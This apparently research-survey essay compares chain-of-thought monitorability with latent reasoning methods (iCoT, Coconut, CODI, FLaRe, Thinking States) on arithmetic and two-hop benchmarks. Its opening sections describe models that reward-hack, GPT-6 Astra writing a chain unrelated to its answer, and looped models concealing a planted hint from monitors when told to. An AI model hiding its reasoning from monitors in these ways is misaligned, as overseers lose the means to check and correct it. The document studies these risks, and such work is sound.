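Korbak and colleagues argue for monitoring chains of thought even though they are incomplete, because a monitor only has to catch some misbehaviour that other checks would miss. Models that exploit flaws in their training or follow malicious instructions often write this in the chain, in phrases as plain as "Let's hack". According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI has said that its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught the agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, had it been running.

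Korbak and colleagues' argument rests on two reasons why a model might put its reasoning into words. The first is necessity, since long reasoning has to pass through the written chain, and models learn from ordinary text to use words in ordinary ways. The second is propensity, a habit of writing reasoning down even when the model could manage without it. They trust necessity more because training can remove a habit. But necessity guarantees only that some of the reasoning appears in the chain. The incriminating part could stay in the hidden states while the chain contains harmless steps, and they warn against taking a clean chain as strong evidence of safety.

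Two-hop questions matter here because they are close to the simplest case of reasoning in which one step depends on another. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) argues that if models struggle with "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" unless they can write out their reasoning, then the much longer planning behind a serious attack may also have to appear in words. The SOCRATES results of Yang, Kassner and colleagues suggest that models need written reasoning for some two-hop questions but can often do without it on others. Without a written chain, the best models would probably keep most of their correct answers when the bridge is a country but lose nearly all of them when it is a year.

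Models that reason in continuous vectors would not need to write out their steps, so Korbak and colleagues want developers to weigh the loss of a readable trace before adopting such a design and to record the decision publicly. They also suggest studying hybrid models that keep part of the reasoning visible.

### The position in late 2026

The strongest recent evidence that monitorability is declining comes from OpenAI. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, acknowledges that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In the tests described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra performed tasks while a second model, the monitor, read its chain of thought, its actions or both. The monitor then answered questions about what Astra had done, such as whether a planted hint had influenced it. The score combined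 how often the monitor caught the behaviour with how often it correctly reported that the behaviour was absent.

A monitor that read only the chain did worse on Astra than on Sol for most chain lengths. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote shorter chains, some of them empty or nearly so. When the researchers compared longer chains of equal length, the gap largely closed in three test environments but remained in two others. In one of those two, which dealt with health questions, a planted opinion shifted Astra's answers while the chain gave reasons that looked independent of it. Yet Astra's final answers there cited the opinion more often than Sol's did, so the omission was confined to the chain. OpenAI concludes that Astra seems to have both less need and less tendency to put its reasoning into words.

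Astra is also much better at controlling how it writes its chain of thought on request. The testers gave it problems with instructions about the reasoning, such as to avoid certain words or write only in lower case. For chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, it complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. In one test, it was asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told to think about anything else. Astra wrote about sunlight on a desk and a ceramic mug, then gave the correct answer. The trace was readable but had nothing to do with the answer, though only because Astra had been told to do that.

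The evidence is less worrying for problems that need substantial reasoning. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide necessary reasoning inside unrelated text, and most of its worrying results come from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring. But fewer problems now need written reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates the length of task that Astra can complete without chain-of-thought at a 50% success rate, probably 15 to 40 minutes of human working time. The possible range is wider, from eight minutes to an hour, because Astra came close to exhausting the test set. The same team's median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, had been that models could pass seven minutes by 2028. Astra's gains were clear on tasks that need sequential steps, including looking up a chain of linked items.

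Other developers report smaller changes. Davies and Bearman quote Google DeepMind as finding its Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than past models, though its chains remain legible. They also quote Anthropic as finding that Claude Mythos 5.1 has slightly more control over its chain than an earlier version. The companies use different tests, so their results can't be ranked against each other.

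Press reports attributed Astra's decline partly to a looped design, which OpenAI has not categorically confirmed. A looped model runs the same stack of layers several times for every token, so it does more hidden computation between words but still writes a chain of thought. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, tested this on Ouro, a family of open looped models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters. The larger model normally runs its 48 layers four times, for an effective depth of 192.

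On five of their eight tasks, Wang and colleagues gave the model the correct answer as a user's guess and checked whether the chain acknowledged relying on it. (The other three used an extra condition in place of a guess.) Some of the correct answers would have come without the guess, and their score allows for this:

$$\text{score} = \min\left(\frac{P(Z \mid X, Y)}{R},\ 1\right), \qquad R = \frac{P(Y \mid X) - P(Y \mid \neg X)}{P(Y \mid X)}$$

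$X$ means that the guess is present, $Y$ that the model answers correctly, and $Z$ that the monitor finds that the chain relies on the guess. If the guess raises accuracy from 40% to 80%, it accounts for at least half of the correct answers, so $R$ is 0.5. A monitor that flags only a quarter of the correct answers then scores 0.5.

When the researchers told the 1.4-billion-parameter model to conceal the guess, increasing the loops from four to eight lowered the score from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic, from 40.8% to 23.6% on science and from 54.4% to 43.6% on engineering. Scores on the other five tasks did not fall consistently. Looped models were not systematically less monitorable than ordinary models of similar size or depth, although those comparisons mixed models with different training. The results from Wang and colleagues therefore support only the limited claim that extra hidden computation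 can make concealment easier on some tasks. The experts Fortune (2026) interviewed worried less about Astra's own chains than that competitors would copy the design and extend it until the reasoning became completely opaque.

### How high the bar is

As a standard for latent methods, ordinary chain-of-thought is high on readability, variable on use and low on completeness. There is no agreed overall score for a latent method to beat, since Davies and Bearman found no leading developer that reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. The decline in Astra is also weak evidence about models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, which can do less reasoning without writing it out and probably depend more on their chains.

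A fair comparison would run the same tests on a latent method and a written chain, with the same base model and questions. The latent method would match the written chain if readers could recover Stevie Wonder about as reliably from either trace, and if swapping him for Michael Jackson produced "Katherine" about as often. The comparison wouldn't require proof that the latent method has no other channel, because that can't be proved for written chains either. The questions should be ones the model can't answer directly, like most of those with a year as the bridge. On easy questions the answer may not depend on the written chain, so a latent method could match it with a trace that has no effect on the answer.

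## Do fully opaque continuous thoughts match chain-of-thought?

Fully opaque continuous thoughts generally don't match chain-of-thought. On grade-school arithmetic, the best early method nearly equals written chain-of-thought in GPT-2, a very small model from 2019, but falls behind it in stronger models. On ProsQA, a set of logic problems about invented categories, continuous thoughts beat written chains by as much as 24 points. However, models do about as well there when they skip the thoughts, so the thoughts can't explain the gain. These results come from models of 7 billion parameters or fewer, mostly around 1 billion, and the tests don't require recalling and linking facts about the world.

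### Three ways to remove the words

The simplest method, stepwise internalisation (iCoT), deletes the written steps and puts nothing in their place. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, start with a model that they have trained to write chains. They then delete the chain from the front, a few tokens at a time, and keep training. On the "Superstition" question, the training text would first lose "The", then "singer", and so on until only "Lula" followed the question. The training objective is

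$$\min_\theta\; -\log P_\theta\big(y,\, z_{1+\min(s(t),\,m):m} \mid x\big), \qquad s(t) = \left\lfloor \Delta\,\frac{t}{T} \right\rfloor$$

where $x$ is the question, $y$ the answer and $z$ the chain of $m$ tokens. At training step $t$, the first $s(t)$ tokens are missing. $T$ is the number of steps in one pass through the data, and $\Delta$ is the number of tokens deleted per pass. Each deletion changes the task abruptly, which made training unstable. Deng and colleagues therefore reset the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights, after each deletion. They also occasionally delete more than the schedule requires, so that the next stage isn't entirely new to the model.

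The finished model has no positions for thoughts and runs exactly like one that answers directly. Trained this way, GPT-2 Small multiplied two nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy, 11 times as fast as with a written chain, while the same model trained only on answers got none right. An older approach, *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), used a separate emulator to predict the hidden states of a model that writes chains, and reached only 10% accuracy on five-digit multiplication.

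iCoT does less well on GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems. GPT-2 Small scored 30%, compared with 41% for a written chain, and Mistral 7B scored 51%, compared with 68%. Phi-3, with 3.8 billion parameters, scored 31%, compared with 74% for a written chain and 28% for training on answers alone, so it gained almost nothing.

Coconut also removes the written steps gradually, but it replaces them with vectors. At stage $k$ of training, Hao and colleagues replace the first $k$ written steps with $k \times c$ continuous thoughts, where $c$ is the number of thoughts per step. With $c = 1$, the "Superstition" chain would become one vector followed by "The mother of Stevie Wonder is Lula." Only the remaining words count towards the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The vector therefore has to help the model predict "Stevie Wonder", which nearly requires it to represent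 him. At the next stage, a vector replaces the second sentence too, so the loss depends only on how well the model predicts "Lula" and no longer on whether it predicts "Stevie Wonder".

Hao and colleagues point out that this loss trains a thought to help predict later text, not to compress the sentence it replaced. They see this as an advantage because the model might find a better representation than language. It also means the model can ignore the thoughts if it can find the answer without them.

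*CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trains one set of weights on two tasks at once, without stages. As the teacher, the model learns to write a chain of thought and an answer. As the student, it produces six continuous thoughts and then the answer. A third loss term pulls the student's hidden states towards the teacher's at a single position, the colon in "The answer is:".

$$L = \alpha L_T + \beta L_S + \gamma D, \qquad D = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{l=1}^{M}\big|\,\text{sg}[u_l] - v_l\,\big|$$

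$L_T$ and $L_S$ are the losses on the teacher's and the student's own tasks, and $D$ is the distance between their hidden states at the colon. $M$ is the number of layers, $u_l$ and $v_l$ are the teacher's and the student's hidden states in layer $l$, and sg ("stop gradient") means that $D$ adjusts only the student's side. The weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set how much each part counts. The teacher's hidden states at the colon draw on the whole written chain, so if the student reaches the same states through its six vectors, it should give the same answer.

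Shen and colleagues omit the last written step from the teacher's chain. If the chain included "The mother of Stevie Wonder is Lula", the teacher could copy "Lula", and its hidden states at the colon before the answer would contain little of the reasoning. Keeping the last step lowered GPT-2's arithmetic score from 43.7% to 31.7%. Removing the alignment term lowered it to 24.5%, not far above the 19.1% of a model trained on answers alone. Most of CODI's advantage over answer-only training therefore depends on matching the teacher's hidden states at that colon.

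### Why the training is slow

When a model learns to write a chain of thought, the correct text is available in advance, so the model can process every position in one forward pass, and each token has its own target. A continuous thought has no target of its own, and the model must compute each thought before it can start the next. Coconut therefore needs $n + 1$ forward passes to train with $n$ thoughts, or seven for the usual six. The model can store earlier results to avoid repeating work, but the passes must still run one after another.

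The thoughts also have no targets of their own. The loss starts with the text that follows them (or, for CODI's alignment term, at the colon before the answer), so updating the first thought requires tracing the error back through every later one. If the tracing stopped partway, the earlier thoughts would get no training signal. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the signal for CODI's first thought comes from six or more steps away, and they expect longer problems to make this worse. Training their 1-billion-parameter Llama took about 48 hours on one A100 GPU.

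iCoT avoids all this because it has no thoughts to pass through. But all three methods need written chains to learn from. When Hao and colleagues trained Coconut in its final format from the start, without the stages, it scored 14.4% on arithmetic, below the 16.5% of a model trained on answers alone. *SIM-CoT* (2025) tries to strengthen the signal by supervising every latent step, which it reports makes training more stable. The expense doesn't rule out somewhat larger models, since *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reproduced both Coconut and CODI on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.

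### The scores

Shen and colleagues presented CODI as the first latent reasoning method to match written chain-of-thought on GSM8K. With GPT-2, it scored 43.7%, compared with 44.1% for written chains. With Llama, it was less accurate than written chains (55.6% versus 61.6%) but much faster, taking 0.27 seconds per problem instead of 0.73. A direct answer took 0.16 seconds.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe repeated these comparisons under one set-up. They trained separate models for each method and dataset, except for CODI with GPT-2 on arithmetic, where they used the released model. The reasoning chains in their arithmetic data contained only equations, such as "10 × 3 = 30". The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

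| Base model | Method | Arithmetic | PrOntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Direct answer | 16.8 | 87.9 | 76.0 |
| GPT-2 Small | Written chain | 41.6 | 99.3 | 74.2 |
| GPT-2 Small | Coconut | 33.1 | 99.0 | 98.0 |
| GPT-2 Small | CODI | 42.2 | 95.1 | 81.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Direct answer | 30.1 | 99.8 | 87.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Written chain | 59.4 | 99.6 | 95.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Coconut | 35.7 | 98.8 | 97.6 |
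| Llama-3.2-1B | CODI | 56.0 | 93.6 | 99.0 |

CODI's arithmetic results hold up well. Coconut's are much weaker on Llama, where it trails chain-of-thought by almost 24 points and beats a direct answer by fewer than six. A later version of the CODI paper had reported 45.3% for Coconut in the same setting. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suspect their figure is lower because of training settings, and defend it by noting that Hao and colleagues got only 31.7% with a Llama model three times the size.

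PrOntoQA is too easy to separate the methods. ProsQA separates them clearly, but with GPT-2 the written chain is a weak baseline. It scored slightly below answering directly, and guessing between the two candidates would be right about half the time. Hao and colleagues found that models writing out their steps often committed to a wrong path early. In one example, the model reached a dead end and invented the rule "Every yumpus is a rempus." Llama made fewer such mistakes, and Coconut's lead over the written chain fell from 23.8 points with GPT-2 to 2.4 with Llama.

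### Stopping the thoughts early

Dilgren and Wiegreffe then tested whether the model's answers depended on the thoughts. They inserted the end-of-thought marker after zero to five thoughts and compared each answer with the one the model gave after all six. They recorded how many thoughts the model needed before its answer stopped changing.

On ProsQA, Coconut needed essentially none of its latent thoughts with either base model. CODI needed 4.0% of them on average with GPT-2 and 0.7% with Llama. On PrOntoQA, every latent model needed less than 1%. The models could therefore skip almost all of their latent reasoning on these two datasets and give the same answers.

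The thoughts might still have made the model more confident in the right answer without changing which answer it ranked first. To check, Dilgren and Wiegreffe replaced each thought with the average thought at that position across many questions, which kept the extra computation but removed anything specific to the question. Accuracy on the two logic sets changed by no more than 0.2 points. The probability of the chosen answer was also close to 1 however many thoughts the model had.

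On arithmetic, by contrast, the GPT-2 models needed 69% of their thoughts with Coconut and 54% with CODI before the answer settled, and the Llama models needed 23% and 38%. Replacing the thoughts with average ones lowered scores by 5.8 to 31.5 points. The thoughts evidently carry information about the particular problem when the task is hard enough, although the answer settles well before the models have used all six.

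### One model that answers in three ways

Early stopping shows that a trained latent model can answer without its latent thoughts, but doesn't explain why it outperforms a model trained to answer directly. The two models were trained differently. The direct model was never trained on written chains, and Coconut with GPT-2 was trained for 50 passes through the data, compared with 25 for the direct and written-chain models.

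To remove these differences, Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained each model to answer directly, with continuous thoughts, or with a written chain of thought, depending on markers after the prompt. The three kinds of answer counted equally in the loss. Since the same weights produce all three, any difference in accuracy must come from what the model does when it answers.

| Trained with | Arithmetic: direct | Arithmetic: latent | Arithmetic: written | ProsQA: direct | ProsQA: latent | ProsQA: written |
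|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | 22.4 | 22.1 | 41.3 | 94.2 | 94.2 | 88.2 |
| Coconut, Llama | 29.2 | 30.1 | 59.4 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 98.4 |
| CODI, GPT-2 | 27.8 | 33.7 | 37.2 | 79.8 | 80.0 | 72.6 |
| CODI, Llama | 36.1 | 33.7 | 53.6 | 96.8 | 96.4 | 94.8 |

On both logic sets, Coconut scored exactly the same with latent thoughts as when answering directly, and CODI's two scores were within 0.4 points of each other. Answering directly, GPT-2 scored 76.0% on ProsQA when trained on answers alone and 94.2% when also trained on written chains and Coconut's progressively shortened versions of them. That increase accounts for most of the advantage that had seemed to come from the latent thoughts.

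Earlier ablations by Hao and colleagues also suggested this. GPT-2 trained with Coconut's stages but without the continuous thoughts scored 95.5% on ProsQA, compared with 97.0% with them. iCoT, which has no continuous thoughts, scored 98.2%. The most likely explanation is that gradually removing the chain teaches the model to find the answer while it reads the rules. Seeing the chains during training may not be enough, since GPT-2 trained with CODI also saw them but scored only 79.8% when answering directly.

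The latent mode still beats the written mode on ProsQA in all four models, by between 1.4 and 7.4 points. But so does the direct answer, by nearly the same amount. Writing out a path gives these small models chances to make mistakes, and avoiding the writing helps whether or not anything replaces it. ProsQA therefore gives no support to the idea that opacity buys accuracy through richer reasoning. (Hao and colleagues attributed the result to a parallel search over several paths, a claim with its own theoretical literature.)

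In the three-mode test on arithmetic, the written mode scored highest for every model. Compared with answering directly, CODI's thoughts raised the GPT-2 score by 5.9 points but lowered the Llama score by 2.4. Dilgren and Wiegreffe report that Cywiński and colleagues, whose method they followed, had found a 4.9-point gain for CODI on the same Llama model. Because these results conflict, it is uncertain whether CODI helps Llama.

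The test may also understate how much continuous thoughts help. Coconut with GPT-2 scored 33.1% on arithmetic when trained only for latent reasoning, but 22.1% in the three-mode model. Training a model to answer directly as well may make it rely less on its thoughts. In Hao and colleagues' ablation, which didn't mix the modes, removing the thoughts from Coconut lowered its arithmetic score from 34.1% to 21.6%. Continuous thoughts probably help small models with arithmetic, but less than written steps do.

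Giving the model more latent tokens doesn't close the gap with chain-of-thought. In *Exploring System 1 and 2 communication for latent reasoning in LLMs*, Coda-Forno, Zhao and colleagues (2025) varied the number of latent tokens in several systems based on GPT-2 and a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen-3. As the number rose, accuracy on GSM8K stayed mostly flat and sometimes fell, as it also did for Coconut. Most of their systems used a second network to produce the latent tokens. A single network with the same number of extra trained input vectors did nearly as well as the best of these systems, which suggests the second network mainly added computation.

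### Newer methods on arithmetic

Some newer methods replace the loop that generates one thought at a time. PCCoT and KaVa refine a block of thoughts together over a few rounds. LaDiR and FLaRe start from random noise and gradually turn it into a thought. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos, 2026) introduces FLaRe, which has some of the best scores so far among opaque methods.

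FLaRe first trains an encoder to compress a chain of equations into eight vectors of 512 numbers each, and a decoder to turn them back into a chain. A second model learns to produce such a code from the question alone. During training it receives mixtures of noise and a real code,

$$z_t = (1 - t)\,\epsilon + t\,\bar{z}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the noise, $\bar{z}$ is the code and $t$ runs from 0 to 1. It learns the direction $\bar{z} - \epsilon$ that leads from one to the other. To answer a new question, it starts from pure noise, takes up to 20 small steps in the direction it predicts, and writes the answer from the resulting thought. In a final stage, the model practises on new questions. It keeps the thoughts that decode to the right answer as further training examples, and an answer loss passes back through all the steps that produced a thought.

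Ouali and colleagues compare these methods on GSM8K, taking scores from the original papers where they exist and running the rest themselves.

| Method | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain | 59.7 | 62.5 | 72.4 |
| Direct answer | 27.3 | 35.0 | 39.2 |
| Coconut | 28.2 | 36.1 | 45.3 |
| iCoT | 32.9 | 36.5 | 42.1 |
| LaDiR | 39.3 | 40.6 | 41.5 |
| PCCoT | 30.6 | 53.4 | 57.4 |
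| CODI | 39.1 | 55.6 | 59.5 |
| KaVa | 46.9 | 56.5 | 65.7 |
| FLaRe | 53.8 | 59.1 | 65.2 |

No latent method matches written chain-of-thought on any of the three models. CODI, which had matched it on GPT-2, is 13 points behind on the larger Llama and 21 behind on Qwen. The earlier match seems largely due to GPT-2's poor written reasoning. FLaRe comes closest on the two smaller models, with 90% to 95% of the written chain-of-thought score. Ouali and colleagues' headline figure of 97%, in about a quarter of the time, comes from a separate speed test. FLaRe also had extra training material, including several solutions per question and 100,000 new questions with answers, so the comparison is somewhat biased in its favor.

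An experiment by Ouali and colleagues bears on the argument that vectors are better because they can hold more. Expanding the thought from 8 vectors to 32 let the decoder reproduce chains more exactly (99.4% correct, up from 96.8%), but the model's accuracy fell from 47.1% to 25.4%. They attribute the drop to the model having to generate every detail the code preserves, which makes a more detailed code harder to produce from the question.

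They also tested whether changing a model's thought changes its answer. They changed one number in an arithmetic question to make a "twin" with a different answer, then inserted the model's thought for the twin while it answered the original. The model gave the twin's answer 97.2% of the time with written chains, compared with 31.8% for CODI, 7.3% for Coconut and 39.7% for FLaRe before its final stage of training. These rates understate how much the models use their thoughts, because a model that gets the twin wrong has no correct thought to insert. Among pairs where FLaRe could answer both questions, its answer followed the inserted thought 91% of the time before the final stage and 76% after it. The final stage raised accuracy but made the answers depend less on the thoughts.

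FLaRe isn't fully opaque, since its decoder can write out a chain from a thought, although the model doesn't use that chain to answer. FLaRe's accuracy tests cover only arithmetic (GSM8K and three similar datasets), not multi-hop questions like the "Superstition" one. Amos and colleagues provide two-hop results for Coconut and iCoT, which they ran as comparisons for a method that thinks in words.

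## Can a latent method that thinks in words match chain-of-thought on two-hop questions?

Thinking States, which Amos and colleagues introduced in February 2026, has a model write short thoughts in words while it is still reading the question. On two versions of a two-hop test, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored almost exactly the same with Thinking States as with chain-of-thought. Coconut, which replaces the written steps with vectors, and iCoT, which deletes them, both scored far lower. However, Thinking States ran only about a fifth faster than chain-of-thought and did much worse on arithmetic. It is also unclear how much the model's answers depend on the thoughts a reader can see.

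### How the cycle works

A model can fail a two-hop question because it works out the first hop too late. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied six ordinary models on prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", which the models had to complete without writing any steps. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which has 32 layers, the bridge entity (the answer to the first hop) first became detectable around layer 9 on average when the model answered correctly, and around layer 12 when it knew both facts but still failed.

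Biran and colleagues then copied a hidden state from a higher layer into a lower one and reran the rest of the pass. At least one such copy produced the right answer for 32% to 66% of the questions that the models had got wrong despite knowing both facts, depending on the model and the position. These figures overstate what a practical method could gain, because a question counted as fixed if any one of several hundred pairs of layers worked. But they suggest that many failures come from running out of layers rather than from missing knowledge.

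Thinking States gives the model a permanent route from its upper layers back to its lower ones, and the route passes through words. The model reads the question in chunks of $c$ tokens and repeats this cycle for each chunk $i$:

$$\tilde{X}_i = X_i + S_i, \qquad H_i = M_\theta(\tilde{X}_i), \qquad Z_{i+1} = T(H_i), \qquad S_{i+1} = C(Z_{i+1})$$

$X_i$ is the chunk after the first layer, and $S_i$ is the state left by the previous chunk, which is zero at the start. The model $M_\theta$ adds the two and runs the sum through its layers up to the second-to-last, with access to all earlier chunks. A small thinking block, $T$, takes the hidden states $H_i$ from that second-to-last layer and writes a short thought, $Z_{i+1}$. A compression block, $C$, turns the thought into the state for the next chunk.

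$T$ and $C$ are each built around a single layer of the same kind as the model's own. $T$ starts training as a copy of the model's last layer, which already helps turn hidden states into words. It generates a thought one token at a time and stops at an end marker. $C$ starts as a copy of the first layer, which already processes words. It processes the whole thought at once and keeps only its outputs at the last $c$ positions, so a state always consists of $c$ vectors, one for each token in the next chunk. The thought is never added to the model's input, so the input doesn't get longer.

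The "Superstition" question can illustrate the cycle, though Amos and colleagues don't use it. Suppose a chunk holds five tokens and the song title takes up four, counting its quotation marks. The first chunk is "The mother of the singer". The model can't work anything out yet, so $T$ writes only the end marker and the next state is zero. The second chunk is "of 'Superstition'". By the upper layers the model has identified the singer, so $T$ writes "Stevie Wonder" and $C$ compresses the name into five vectors. The third chunk begins with "is". The model adds the first vector to that token just after the first layer, which leaves 27 of its 28 layers to get from Stevie Wonder to "Lula". Someone checking the answer would see the note "Stevie Wonder" attached to the song title.

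### Training on given thoughts

The correct thoughts are available during training, so $C$ can compute every state before the model processes any chunks. The model can then process all the chunks in one parallel pass while $T$ learns to predict each thought. This is teacher forcing, which also works for written chains but not for Coconut's vectors.

Amos and colleagues timed training with a fixed input of 128 tokens and found that ten recurrent steps made Coconut-style training about ten times slower, while the time for Thinking States stayed nearly constant. With teacher forcing, however, the model trains on correct thoughts but must later rely on its own. An early mistake can then lead to a situation that training didn't cover, which is also a problem for written chains.

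The method also requires a position in the question for each thought. Amos and colleagues insert a marker where a reasoning step becomes possible, then assign the step to the token just before the marker and delete the marker. If several steps become possible at the same point, they assign the steps to successive tokens. If the text runs out, they join the remaining steps with a separator.

For arithmetic, they had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much stronger model, place the markers. They told it to put each one immediately after the word that supplied the last piece of information needed. In one example they gave it, Hannah's first dog eats 1.5 cups of food a day and her second eats twice as much. The marker for "1.5 × 2 = 3" goes right after "twice as much", before the part of the problem about how much the third dog eats.

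Amos and colleagues kept 375,101 of the 385,620 problems, discarding those in which Gemini had changed the wording of the question or the steps. This check confirms that the text is unchanged, but it can't detect a misplaced marker. A late marker would train the model to think later than necessary, and an early one would train it to produce a result before it had read the numbers.

### Reading a question quickly

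Once the model is in use, it has to generate its own thoughts, and each state depends on the thought before it. Reading chunk by chunk would be slow. Because most thoughts are empty, Amos and colleagues start by assuming that all of them are.

The model processes the whole question in one parallel pass with every state set to zero, and $T$ then shows which chunks produce a real thought. Everything up to and including the first such chunk is correct, because the states feeding into it really were zero. The model keeps that part, adds the new state to the next chunk and reprocesses the question from there, with the remaining states still set to zero. It repeats this until a pass produces no new thoughts.

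A question with $R$ real thoughts takes exactly $R + 1$ passes, however many chunks it has. The procedure produces exactly the same thoughts as reading chunk by chunk. The "Superstition" illustration has one real thought, so the model needs two passes, and the second covers only "is". A question with a real thought in every chunk would gain nothing from the procedure.

### The two-hop results

Amos and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with each method and tested it in two settings. In the first, the fine-tuning data contained the facts needed for the questions, so the model had to learn and then combine them. In the second, they chose questions to fit what the base model already knew, so they mainly tested whether it could recall and combine that knowledge. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

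| Method | Facts in the training data | Facts already known |
|---|---|---|
| Written chain-of-thought | 54.79 | 43.07 |
| Thinking States | 54.91 | 43.05 |
| Coconut | 33.71 | 32.60 |
| iCoT | 28.84 | 36.31 |
| No steps | 33.47 | 31.92 |

The control in the last row, a model trained only on questions and answers, got about a third of the questions right. Written steps raised accuracy by 21 points in the first setting and 11 in the second, and Thinking States raised it by the same amounts.

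Coconut gained less than one point over the model with no steps in either setting. This is the most direct evidence available on whether opaque continuous thoughts help with two-hop questions. Amos and colleagues' Coconut model scored 32.65% on arithmetic, close to what other researchers have obtained with models of similar size, which suggests that they tuned it adequately even though it was a rival to their own method. The comparison leaves out CODI, which did better than Coconut on arithmetic, so another opaque method could still help with two-hop questions.

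iCoT beat the model with no steps only on facts that the base model already knew. That fits the earlier finding that models have trouble combining two newly learned facts unless they write out a step. A Thinking States model gets to put the first result into words, and it did best, relative to the other latent methods, in exactly the setting where ordinary models have the most trouble.

Amos and colleagues don't report error bars for these scores or the number of test questions. With 1,000 questions, each score would have a margin of error of about three points. In the second setting, the two methods differ by 0.02 points. If each score comes from a single run on the same questions, a difference that small requires at least about 3,300 questions, which would reduce the margin to under two points. A second training run could still shift the scores by an unknown amount. It is safer to say that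 the two methods are within a few points of each other than that they are equal. The 21-point lead over Coconut is too large for this uncertainty to matter much.

Thinking States may also have matched the written chain partly because the written chain itself scored low. Even with a written chain, the model got 57% of the questions wrong in the setting meant to use facts it knew. If fine-tuning damaged the model's recall, both methods would fail on questions that needed the lost facts and score alike for a reason unrelated to how they combine facts. Testing each hop separately would show whether the model had lost those facts.

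Thinking States was only 1.19 times as fast as the written chain in the first setting and 1.23 times as fast in the second. Answering with no steps was about twice as fast as the written chain, so even skipping the chain entirely saved only about half the time. Thinking States uses some of that time to generate thoughts and reread the end of the question. A written chain shortened to the singer's name might be about as fast as Thinking States, and it would need no extra blocks.

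The evidence comes from a single preprint, on Thinking States. Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026) still cite its February version in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, although two of the three worked on the method. No independent replication seems to have appeared by early October 2026.

### Why arithmetic goes worse

On grade-school word problems, Thinking States scored 42.22%, compared with 60.50% for the written chain, and ran 2.66 times as fast. It scored about eight points higher than the best method without a readable trace. Extra computation doesn't explain that lead, because giving Coconut more barely changed its accuracy. Coconut scored 32.65% with six continuous thoughts, peaked at 33.48% with nine, and scored 32.65% again with 21. By 21 thoughts, its speed advantage over a written chain had shrunk from 3.14 times to 1.38 times.

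Amos and colleagues trace part of the gap to what they call state ambiguity. The question in a word problem often comes in the last sentence, but a Thinking States model generates its thoughts as it processes the earlier text. In their example, Richard's building has 15 floors with eight units each, and three-quarters of the units are occupied. The model calculates that 90 of the 120 units are occupied. The question, which comes next, is how many units are unoccupied on each floor. The model subtracts 90 from 120 and answers 30, the number of unoccupied units in the whole building. When the question is moved to the front, the same model calculates that six units on each floor are occupied and correctly answers two.

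Amos and colleagues tested this explanation by moving the final question to the start of every problem the model had got wrong. Accuracy rose to 48.65%, closing about a third of the gap to the written chain, even though the model had never seen problems in that form during training. But because they changed only the problems the model had failed, the score could only go up. Moving the question in the other problems might have made some correct answers wrong, and a few of the failed problems might have come out right after any rewording. The experiment supports the explanation for some of the errors, but it doesn't show how much accuracy would change if the question were moved in every problem.

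Two-hop questions may largely avoid this problem because of their word order. "The mother of the singer of" comes before the song title, so by the time the model can identify Stevie Wonder, it has already processed the request for his mother. Even if the title came first, the singer's name would be an obvious thing to note. A two-hop question also needs only one intermediate result, while an arithmetic problem may need several, each of which has to be the right one.

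Two further experiments on arithmetic show how much accuracy depends on the details of the design. Accuracy fell by almost 20 points when $T$ took its input from a low layer instead of one near the top. It also depended on chunk size, and was highest with chunks of about eight tokens. With small chunks, the thinking block had too little to work with and the model had to stop more often. With large ones, several dependent steps could fall within the same chunk, so the later steps couldn't benefit from the earlier ones having gone back through the model.

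Thinking States does avoid some mistakes that written chains make. Of the problems it solved, the written chain got about 12% wrong. One of these asks for the June income of a bakery that makes ten dozen doughnuts a day and sells them at $2 each. The written chain reached the correct answer, $7,200, then needlessly multiplied it by six.

Later work suggests that a model need not lose much accuracy on arithmetic when it leaves its chain of thought unwritten. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) describes LOTUS, a model that passes its input through the same layers repeatedly. It reports that LOTUS scored 68.13% on GSM8K, compared with 68.41% for a written chain, and that the thinking took 0.14 seconds instead of 0.96. These arithmetic results can't be carried over to two-hop questions.

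Thinking States did better than written chains on two synthetic tasks that involve tracking a changing quantity over many steps. In one, Alice and Bob take turns flipping a coin or leaving it alone, and the model has to say which side ends up showing. In the other, it follows the values of several variables. Neither task requires knowledge of the world. After training on short sequences, Thinking States still worked on longer ones, and it generalised better than the written chain. Writing a note after every move suits these tasks well because each new note depends only on the last one and the current move.

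### Whether the thoughts carry the answer

The thoughts are readable because $T$ writes ordinary words and is trained on reasoning steps that a person can follow. This helped Amos and colleagues in their work on state ambiguity. They read the thoughts behind wrong answers, noticed that the model was often calculating the wrong quantity, and tested this idea by changing the problems. With Coconut, they would first have needed a way to read the vectors.

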